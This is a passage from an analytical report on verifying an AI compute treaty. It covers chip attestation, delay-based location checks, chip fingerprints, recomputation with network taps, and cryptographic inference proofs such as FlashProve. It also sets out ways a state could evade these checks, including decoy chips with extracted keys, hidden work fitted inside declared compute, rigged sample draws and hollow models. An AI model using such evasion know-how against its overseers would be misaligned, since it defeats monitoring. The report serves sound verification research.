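| Building a hidden site with 10,000 chips | Deterred, sometimes missed | Inspectors have no address to visit, but informants and intelligence agencies have about 290 days to find one |
| Buying chips in secret through resellers | Deterred, often missed | Documents can reveal careless buyers, but a state can forge its own |
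| Carrying out an undeclared 29-day run at the declared site | Usually missed | It fits between visits, and busy chips look normal; a member of staff might report it |
| Declaring a run but giving a false account of its model, code or total FLOP | Usually missed | Inspectors cannot observe the computation, and the owner controls the logs |

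## What chip attestation and location checks add

Inspectors usually miss an undeclared run at the declared site because the owner controls the software that reports what the chips are doing. The third stage adds attestation and location checks, so some of the evidence would come from the chips themselves.

Both methods already exist in some form. Attestation helps protect chips against hackers, and the American government wants location checks to stop smuggling. The example agreement needs an account of what 100,000 chips did all year, which is harder to provide than what either of those purposes requires.

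### How attestation works

Digital signatures use a pair of linked keys. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Attestation takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, where the owner should be unable to read it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip measures its own firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and its settings. Measuring means computing a short fingerprint, which comes out differently if anyone has changed the firmware.
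3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints together. Because the number is new, the owner cannot replay a recording of an old reply.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

Nvidia offers a version of this in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. A program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but its other features also cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

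At the example site, attestation could replace a sample with a full count. Inspectors who checked 60 servers had about a 45 per cent chance of noticing that the owner had moved 1,000 chips. If every chip had to answer a challenge, 1,000 replies would be missing. Non-working replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case couldn't answer either, because they would have no key to sign with.

### What a signed reply leaves out

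Firmware runs at a lower level than the program that trains a model. The same approved firmware could support a run of 10^26 FLOP, a chatbot or a weather simulation, so passing attestation shows that the chip is genuine and unaltered but not what it is computing. The table compares Nvidia's current attestation with the questions that would arise under a treaty.

| Question | Does the attestation answer it? | What a treaty would still need |
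|---|---|---|
| Is this one of the declared chips? | Yes, on recent chips | Keys that the owner cannot extract |
| Is it running approved firmware and settings? | Yes, on recent chips | A list of approved values that both states trust |
| How many operations has it done this year? | No | A counter that the owner cannot reset or bypass |
| Did it take part in a large training run? | No | Signed records of which chips worked together, and on what |
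| Did it do undeclared work between declared jobs? | No | A record without gaps |
| Does the state have other chips elsewhere? | No | Evidence from outside the chips |

Even a perfect counter would not show whether the owner had to declare a run. Like monthly totals, it could give the same number for one huge run as for thousands of small jobs. To tell these apart, the chips would also have to record which other chips they exchanged data with.

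Baker and colleagues think chips could eventually log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Even if a verifier can trust the chip's system software, it still has to establish what code ran and where the model and data were, despite the owner's efforts to disguise them. An owner might, for example, split one training run into jobs that look unrelated. Establishing these facts is the hardest part, and Baker and colleagues list it among their open research problems.

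Some companies are trying to fill the gap. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected area of an AI chip and confirms, with only a yes or a no, whether the chip is training or running a particular model. If the software worked against a determined state, it would answer several of the table's questions for known chips. It would still depend on the chip owner's cooperation and could not detect training at a hidden data centre.

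### How a location check works

A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel there and back at a limited speed, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away:

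200,000 × 0.003 ÷ 2 = 300 km

The chip may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. It could be farther away only if the signal took a faster route. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, which would raise the limit to 450 kilometres. The difference hardly matters for catching smugglers, but a verifier checking on a state should assume the higher speed.

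One landmark can show that the chip is somewhere inside a circle, and several narrow the area to where their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document that draws on interviews with seven professors, describes how to do this over the internet. The landmarks start by timing signals to one another, which shows how delay relates to distance in their region. Each then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps only the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal. Officials would act only on suspicious readings that persisted for hours or days.

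To convert delay into distance, the design document recommends a curve that about 95 per cent of the landmarks' measurements fit under. This gives a smaller area than a conversion based on the speed of light. But the curve describes ordinary internet traffic, and a state with a private cable could send replies faster than the curve allows. According to the document, such an attack would probably need considerable money and expertise, but a state has both.

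Estimates of how accurately these checks can locate a chip range from tens to hundreds of kilometres. The design document cites studies that came within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a radius of 79 kilometres for a chip in a region with many landmarks, and 298 kilometres for one whose nearest landmark was farther away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a best case of about 20 miles (32 kilometres), a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With that margin of error, officials could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks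 could give good accuracy worldwide, so global coverage need not be expensive.

### What a fast or slow reply means

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* explains, a long delay is not evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden region, because someone may have slowed the reply deliberately.

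This suits export controls fairly well. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. As long as it answers a nearby landmark quickly, officials can rule out China. If it stops answering, they can ask the buyer why. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive. They would run it continuously as a first alarm and send inspectors when a reading looked wrong. The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips have to be switched on and connected to answer.

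In the example agreement, the check would catch an owner who moved 10,000 declared chips to another province. It would probably not catch one who moved them across town, unless inspectors had put a landmark inside the declared building. A reply to that landmark within 0.05 milliseconds would place a chip within 5 kilometres of it by fibre, but the chip would have to sign the reply very quickly or in a precisely known time.

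The check would reveal nothing about chips missing from the declaration. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A state could rent chips in a third country, carry out its undeclared run there and bring the weights home, while every chip correctly reported that it was where it should be.

### Owners who attack their own chips

Cloud customers use attestation to protect themselves against hackers and untrustworthy hosts. But under a treaty, the possible attacker owns the chips and can study them in a national laboratory for years. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its protected computing features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Such an attacker might extract a chip's secret key and put it in a decoy, which would answer from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere.

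In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that older chips such as H100s appear to have some protection against an owner reinstalling outdated firmware. They think this protection is probably too weak for verification, so states might need new chips.

How serious this is depends on whether an attacker has to break each chip separately. If a laboratory needed a week to extract each key, making decoys for 10,000 chips would take about 190 years, and 100 laboratories would still need almost two years. A software flaw that exposed every key for one chip model would let the owner make all the decoys at once. Designers should therefore worry more about whether breaking one chip makes the next much easier to break than about whether anyone can ever break one.

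Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a stored key, using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their test makes many parts of a chip update a shared counter at once, and the order of the updates differs from chip to chip. A verifier would record each chip's results before sale for many starting numbers, or seeds. Later it would send the chip one of those seeds, which the owner could not predict, and compare the result with the record.

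They tried this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. If the single-run error rate held at the example site, one round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of the 100,000 chips. The rate might be higher there, because each chip could be confused with far more others. Tee and Happel do not know whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, warms up or is moved.

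Timing is a bigger difficulty for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, thousands of times longer than the signal's journey across a few hundred kilometres of fibre. An owner who found a way to run the test just 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds:

200,000 × 0.029 ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

That would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Fingerprints may therefore be more useful at first for on-site inspections than for remote checks from internet landmarks.

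### Trials and American law

Most practical work on location checks comes from the effort to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced AI chips, possibly including regular location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion.

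The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

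By then, Nvidia had privately demonstrated similar optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software measured how long chips took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it was about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. Transformer reports that engineers have also demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

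On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as the example agreement has at one site. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date or list of the chips covered, and that nobody outside the company had checked its figures.

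The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December it had not yet passed but was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

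The Chip Security Act may not lead to landmark-based location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version counts periodic audits as one acceptable mechanism and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random.

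Export controls could still show how often chips fail to respond even when their owners follow the rules, how many false alarms officials can handle and whether smugglers can evade the checks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods tested this way could later support international agreements. But the law would apply only to chips sent abroad. Under the example agreement, China would also want to check chips inside the United States, where American export law gives nobody a reason to track them.

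### Why old chips matter for years

Suppose that from today every new AI chip can attest to everything the treaty needs, and that the world's installed computing power grows 2.5 times a year. The growth rate is an assumption. If nobody retires an old chip, the share of computing power that can attest after n years is 1 − 1/2.5^n:

| Years from now | Total computing power (today = 1) | Share that can attest |
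|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 6.25 | 84 per cent |
| 3 | 15.6 | 94 per cent |

If computing power only doubled each year, the shares would be 50, 75 and 88 per cent.

These percentages make the problem look as if it solves itself, but the old chips are still there and can do as much as before. If one state has a million of them, with the speed and efficiency of those in the example, they perform:

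1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^20) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

Nearly 8,000 such chips are enough for one run in a year, so the state would have to retire, modify or closely watch more than 99 per cent of its million old chips to leave too few for a run. Even as a share of the total, the old chips would take about five years to fall to 1 per cent, the level of hidden compute that Plan A tolerates.

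Retiring old chips would help, though perhaps not quickly. Owners usually replace chips that still work, because newer ones are cheaper to run. A state that wanted chips for a secret run could buy the discarded ones and pay more for electricity. An agreement would therefore need a rule for scrapping chips, with inspectors present when owners destroyed them.

### Waiting, replacing or retrofitting

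States could replace the old chips early. At the H100 price in the MIRI draft, replacing a million comparable chips would cost around $31 billion, excluding installation. Manufacturers would also need time to design the new chips and produce enough of them.

A firmware update would be much cheaper. AI Frontiers quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who does not expect location checks to take Nvidia much work, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate. The demonstrations on H100s support this. However, an update cannot strengthen the physical protection around a key, so it may work against smugglers but fail against a state.

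Estimates of timing probably differ partly because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald, who write about export controls, include delay-based checks among the methods that officials could introduce within about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, but they assume that the cheater is a state.

Baker and colleagues suggest network taps and power sensors, which could cover old chips without relying on the chips' own security features. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that combines simple verification devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have examined, where they can analyse the results confidentially.

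If technicians instead attached a secure processor to each chip, engineers could probably add location checks in less than a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. A strong version of the processor might make those checks unnecessary, because it could enforce the rules wherever the chip was.

To retrofit the million old chips, technicians would have to visit 200 sites if each data centre held 5,000, and they could only fit devices to chips that somebody had already found. Gathering the old chips in fewer places, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, would make this easier. For several years, the example agreement would probably have to use remote attestation for new chips and more intrusive monitoring for the rest.

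### Whose chip and whose key

Chinese officials have already objected to tracking. They rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times. Nvidia denies that it can disable chips remotely. "There is no kill switch," it told CNBC about its monitoring software, in a statement carried by Vietnam Star. The company describes the software as optional for customers, but now plans to require it for some.

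Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would not require remote shutdown either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), a report on the committee's 42–0 vote, also notes that the bill did not force companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown.

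Even a Chinese buyer who accepts that today's firmware only reports a location has reason to fear what a later update could do. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect. Firmware updates make retrofits cheap, but they also leave owners dependent on the company that writes the updates.

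Technically, attestation and shutdown are separate. A signed reply does not change how the chip works. Nvidia also publishes the code of the monitoring program that runs on the customer's server, so that customers can see what it collects. An agreement could allow signed replies and forbid remote control, but the owner would still have to trust that a closed chip contained no hidden functions.

The state that receives the replies has the opposite worry, that they could be faked. If Beijing were checking an American site full of Nvidia chips, it would rely on an American company to issue the keys, write the firmware, set the approved values and decide whether each chip passes. Washington could secretly order that company to certify 10,000 keys held in ordinary software. The software would then answer every challenge correctly while the real chips ran at a hidden site. The United States would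 have the same doubts about Chinese-made chips with Chinese keys.

Current American policy may make a shared system harder to build. Nvidia's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure due to go into the defence bill, is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China's declared sites would then contain mostly Chinese chips and older American ones. Even if chips worldwide were replaced quickly, attestation on the Chinese side would depend largely on Chinese manufacturers, whom Washington does not trust.

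Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. They want engineers to develop open designs for the security features, so that experts from both countries could examine those designs. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the design, but nobody can yet do this at the scale a treaty would need.

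Fingerprints might make governments less dependent on the manufacturer. American and Chinese inspectors could record each chip's fingerprint together during a visit and keep their own copies. Neither government would then need the manufacturer's key to recognise the chip later, although it still would not know what the chip was computing. Separate devices may be easier to agree on, because engineers from both countries could choose the parts, take samples apart and watch the installation. Other methods would rerun the work on machines both sides trust, so neither would have to trust the chips being checked.

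## What recomputation and cryptographic proofs add

If states do not trust the chips at a site, they can check the computations instead. Trusted machines can rerun part of the work, or the site's owner can supply a mathematical proof that a stated computation took place. Engineers have built prototypes of both methods for inference, but much less for training, which the example agreement covers.

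### Rerunning part of the work

At the declared site, recomputation might take five steps:

1. Technicians divide the 100,000 chips into about 780 groups of 128. They fit a network tap to every cable into or out of each group.
2. Every minute, the taps produce a fingerprint of the traffic, and the owner produces one of the code and data in the group's memory. These fingerprints serve as cryptographic commitments.
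3. Once the rival has the commitments, the two governments pick some groups and minutes at random.
4. For each pick, the owner loads the code, the model and the incoming data onto trusted machines, which check them against the fingerprints.
5. The machines run that minute again, compare the output with the tap's record and report only whether the two match.

The taps allow a small machine to check a very large run. A set of 128 trusted chips is enough to repeat one minute of a group's work, because the incoming data include whatever the other 99,872 chips contributed. The taps can store a fingerprint of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. If a group sent out a terabyte a second, a minute's traffic would fill 60 terabytes, but its fingerprint would take only 32 bytes. The owner would still have to keep the data or be able to regenerate them.

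Taps between groups don't record what happens inside a group, but this matters little here because a single group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Any faster run has to send data through the taps, and the owner has to explain that data in a way that rerunning the computation confirms. An extra cable could bypass the taps, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring.

A simpler version uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The owner commits to each checkpoint, and trusted machines repeat the training between two of them. This needs no taps, but it covers only the run that the owner declares, not the site's other work. The verifier should always rerun the beginning of the run. Otherwise a state could secretly train a model elsewhere, bring it to the site and present it as the untrained starting point of a smaller run.

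### How much a small sample can show

In a year, the example site can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. A hidden run at the threshold would take up this share of it:

10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^27) ≈ 7.9 per cent

The share is the same whether the owner uses every chip for 29 days or a tenth of them for 290 days. If the two governments pick 60 group-minutes at random over the year, the chance that at least one falls in the hidden run is:

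1 − 0.921^60 ≈ 99.3 per cent

Rerunning all 60 would take 128 trusted chips about an hour. Routine visits to the same site would usually miss the run.

This result assumes that the owner gives a false account of whole minutes. An owner could instead spread the hidden work thinly across every minute. If the declared work took 55 seconds and the hidden run used the other five, the rerun would produce the right output and finish slightly early. Inspectors who tolerated a 10 per cent difference in timing would miss the entire hidden run. To catch it, they would have to know quite precisely how long the declared work should take on those chips, which is still an unsolved problem. An owner could also write slow code for the declared work to make room for hidden work.

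### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

AI chips round their results after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the final result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds down twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A large chip splits such sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next.

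Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that results also depend on the low-level program and on how many requests a chip processes together. Language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of a reply.

Verifiers can allow for small differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which compares the tokens in a reply with the predictions of a trusted reference copy of the model. Their methods almost perfectly detect models compressed to 4-bit numbers, according to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). But any tolerance allows some cheating to go undetected, and a verifier needs the model, the text and the random seed to make the comparison.

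The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper from MIRI, shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the chip. Requiring an exact match would prevent a cheater from passing off changes as rounding differences. However, the paper deals with inference, and training is harder because each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can build up. Frequent checkpoints would help by letting each rerun start from a saved state and cover fewer steps.

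False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. If an honest rerun failed 1 per cent of the time, 60 checks a year would have about a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. If it failed once in 100,000, the chance would be 0.06 per cent. Song, an independent researcher whose paper is unreviewed, reports no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks of arithmetic from five models. That is encouraging, although one minute of computation on 128 chips contains a great many blocks.

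### Machines that both sides trust

Someone has to own the trusted machines, which will briefly hold the most valuable secrets at the site. In the two-part scheme from Harack and colleagues, ordinary data centres would get only narrow-purpose verification hardware, and the trusted machines would sit in one mutually verified data centre.

This division leaves less to inspect. A device that only fingerprints traffic is far simpler than an AI chip, so engineers from both countries could take samples apart and agree on what it does. They would then have to examine the machines in one small building instead of 100,000 chips. That would still be a lot of work because, as Harack and colleagues note, reliable digital verification usually means examining the whole stack, from hardware to software.

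They discuss putting the building on neutral ground. A site in the owner's country would protect the owner's secrets better but give it more chances to tamper with the machines, and a site in the rival's country would do the reverse.

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted building. With secure multi-party computation or fully homomorphic encryption, machines can calculate on data that none of the participants can read. Both add significant overhead, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), so they would suit small checks better than reruns of large training jobs.

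MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a 2026 draft design for governments that trust each other very little. One of its example rules would make developers report AI systems during and after training. They would give at least one independent body commitments to every checkpoint and to the training data used along the way, without revealing the checkpoints or the data. These commitments would expose few of a developer's secrets and let inspectors ask about a particular week, even long afterwards. Another example rule would allow only approved systems to run, even inside the company that built them.

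Such governments will struggle to agree on chips for the trusted machines. If a rerun needs the same model of chip as the original, Chinese inspectors checking an American site would have to rely on American chips for both the original computation and the rerun. Exact simulation might solve this by using software to imitate the owner's chip on hardware from somewhere else. Simulation would probably be much slower, which is another reason to keep the samples short.

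OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated a small version of confidential checking with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The evaluator could test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer did not see the test questions. This suggests that two parties can produce a joint result without exchanging secrets. But these partners wanted the demonstration to work, whereas a mutually verified data centre would have to withstand two governments with strong reasons to attack it.

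### How FlashProve proves a reply

A cryptographic proof can verify a computation without a trusted machine to repeat it. The most prominent example is FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers and academic collaborators released on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could become part of "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

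The provider first publishes a commitment to a model's weights. After the model answers a request, the provider produces a proof that the committed model gives that answer to that request. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof without learning the weights.

To produce a proof, the provider's software writes the calculation's intermediate numbers in a very long table, where fixed equations link each number to others. It then encodes the table with a Reed-Solomon code, the type of code that lets a scratched CD play correctly. The encoding spreads every entry over the whole table, so one false number causes errors almost everywhere, and a verifier can catch a false calculation by checking a few random positions. Extra random numbers in the table keep those positions from revealing anything about the weights.

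The main figures come from Anthropic's own tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the software handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens would take about nine seconds. The proof for that request was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, but the same commitment could then serve roughly 16 million requests.

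This is rapid progress. VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Infobae takes that figure from Anthropic's technical report. It also mentions Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code.

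Proving remains expensive. Help Net Security puts the overhead at about 72 times the processing that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs per chip, and at about 94 times under the heaviest load. A company that proved every request would need dozens of extra chips for each one that served customers. If it proved one request in 1,000, the added cost would be modest:

72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 per cent

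At 94 times, the added share would be 9.4 per cent. Anthropic's baseline was reading a prompt, which usually takes less work per token than writing a reply, so the added share of a company's whole bill might be smaller.

### Committing before the sample is drawn

Proving one request in 1,000 deters cheating only if the provider cannot tell in advance which request it will have to prove. Otherwise, it could answer that one with the approved model and use another for the remaining 999. The provider must therefore commit to every reply before anyone draws the sample, and then prove the sampled replies.

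The provider must not control the draw either. Some systems calculate the sample from the commitment itself to avoid waiting for an outside random number. A cheater can then make a harmless change to the commitment, look at the new sample and repeat until the sample misses every false reply. Song reports that this kind of search took 12.5 milliseconds in a scheme by Lim and Yong. In the recomputation example, where an honest draw of 60 misses the hidden run 0.7 per cent of the time, an owner who could redraw freely would need about 140 attempts.

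Two governments could settle this by each fixing a secret random number in advance and combining the two numbers after the owner has committed. This also protects the owner, because the rival could not steer the sample towards a military project.

Sampling works best against cheating that must be repeated many times. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, uses a forbidden model for 10,000 of them and proves a random sample of 1,000. The sample has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all 10,000. If the provider uses the forbidden model only once, the sample misses it 99.9 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a forbidden training run, which is spread over billions of small calculations, but likely to miss a single request for help in designing a pathogen.

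### What a valid proof leaves open

According to Solberg, who works on a competing system at the company MoonMath.ai, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token of a reply, the one the model ranks highest after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots use to vary their answers, or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

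A larger difficulty is that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, because its equations require exact numbers, while ordinary services use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position. This is expected, since Solberg reports that the two versions prefer different tokens 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. At 6.8 per cent, if each position were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 times.

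Under a treaty, an honest state could therefore fail the check on its normal service. It could avoid this by running the integer version for everyone, as Solberg's Sable requires. On one 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's integer version chose the same top token as the ordinary version 86.3 per cent of the time. On standard tests with two other models, it scored within two percentage points of the ordinary version. When serving 32 conversations at once, it generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit format.

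Song's design, by contrast, leaves the service as it is and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation fall within a permitted rounding error. At the default setting, however, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

The figures in the table come from each system's own developers.

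| System | Model tested | Cost of proving | Main difficulty for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times vLLM's processing | Covers at most 1,024 tokens at a time, on an integer version of the model |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times its own inference | Does not hide data, so about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times inference | Tolerates a large share of false computation at its default setting |

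Anthropic describes its work as intermediate progress and does not consider FlashProve ready for normal use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026). Help Net Security adds that the team does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the running code all match. Rivals would want to confirm that they do before relying on the result.

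They would also need to agree on which commitment belongs to which model. Ticong points out that a customer has to get the commitment from someone other than the service under test. A regulator that tested a model for dangerous abilities could record the model's commitment at the same time, and later proofs would show that the company was still serving the model it had submitted.

Song notes that a proof shows the provider holds a valid record of the work but not which processor did it. This is the most serious gap for verifying a limit on training, because the provider could produce the record afterwards on other machines. Infobae reports that regulators might use FlashProve to confirm companies' commitments about how they use their computing capacity, but a proof alone is weak evidence that companies have kept those commitments.

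The Hollow-LLM attack makes the problem worse. Gong, Liu and Li, whose work Song summarises, found that a provider can fill a nominally huge model with zeros or other simple patterns, so that running it takes very little computation. The proofs would all still be valid. In the example agreement, an owner could claim that it used 100,000 chips throughout March to serve customers with such a model, prove a sample of the replies and use most of the chips for a secret training run. Taps and timing checks would be harder to fool because they measure what the chips at the site did.

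### Proofs of training

Nobody appears to have produced a cryptographic proof of training for a model near the frontier. Published systems mostly prove inference or fine-tuning (limited further changes to an existing model). *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove something narrower, that a model was trained on an authorised dataset, without revealing the data or the model. This could help with a rule on what data developers may train on, but it would not show how many operations they used.

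Training runs the model, as inference does, but it also has to work out how each weight contributed to the model's errors, change the weights, and repeat this perhaps 100,000 times. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare a commitment for one fixed set of weights. At that speed, a single machine would take more than seven years to prepare one for every step, though many machines could share the work.

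If somebody built a system for training with FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving the whole of the example run would keep the entire site busy for:

72 × 29 days ≈ 2,090 days, or nearly six years

Proving a thousandth of the run would take about two days. As with replies, the developer would commit to all the steps before anyone drew the sample. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss a single false step, such as one where the developer swapped in a different model. The verifier would also have to confirm that each step began with exactly the weights the previous one produced, which is easy to do by comparing fingerprints.

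Recomputation is therefore likely to be used to verify training before proofs are, because a rerun works with ordinary arithmetic and takes roughly as much compute as the original work. Unlike a proof, however, a rerun requires the code and weights to leave the owner's machines, even if they only go to a building that both sides have inspected.

### What the rival would learn

With taps on every connection and a trusted place to rerun samples, the rival could for the first time find out what the chips used in the declared run did on the other 336 days. The chance of discovering an undeclared 29-day run would be about 99 per cent over a year, as long as the timing checks were tight. The owner would also find it much harder to give a false total, because trusted machines could count the operations in each sampled minute and inspectors could add them up without guessing whether the site worked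 at 30 or 50 per cent efficiency.

These results depend on work from the earlier stages. Inspectors must have counted the chips, traced the cables and confirmed that no group bypasses its tap. The declaration must state what each group was doing. Someone must also keep the commitments from 100,000 chips safe for as long as the rival may ask about them.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips has no taps and submits no commitments or proofs, so these checks don't cover it. A state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to move its work there once its declared site was closely monitored. Strong checks on known chips therefore make it more urgent to search for unknown ones, and a government would be making a mistake if it cut intelligence work to pay for taps.

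## Whether weak early stages get strengthened or stay

The checks that could reveal what the example site computed all come late in a staged agreement. To reach them, the two governments would have to keep agreeing to tighter checks for years after signing. Arms control has the longest record of whether governments do that.

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a nuclear test ban first and add controls afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States refused because it expected to be left with a ban without controls. Western governments also worried that pledges alone would give the public an illusion of progress.

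### The test ban of 1963

Test-ban talks began in 1955 and stalled over underground explosions, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from eight countries proposed a network of at least 170 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they expected the network to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

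Histories often reduce the later deadlock to two numbers, the three inspections a year that Moscow offered and the seven that Washington wanted. Daley treats both as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Declassified records show that the American number changed over time. Officials long worked with 20 inspections, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory each year. By the end of 1962 they considered eight to ten enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

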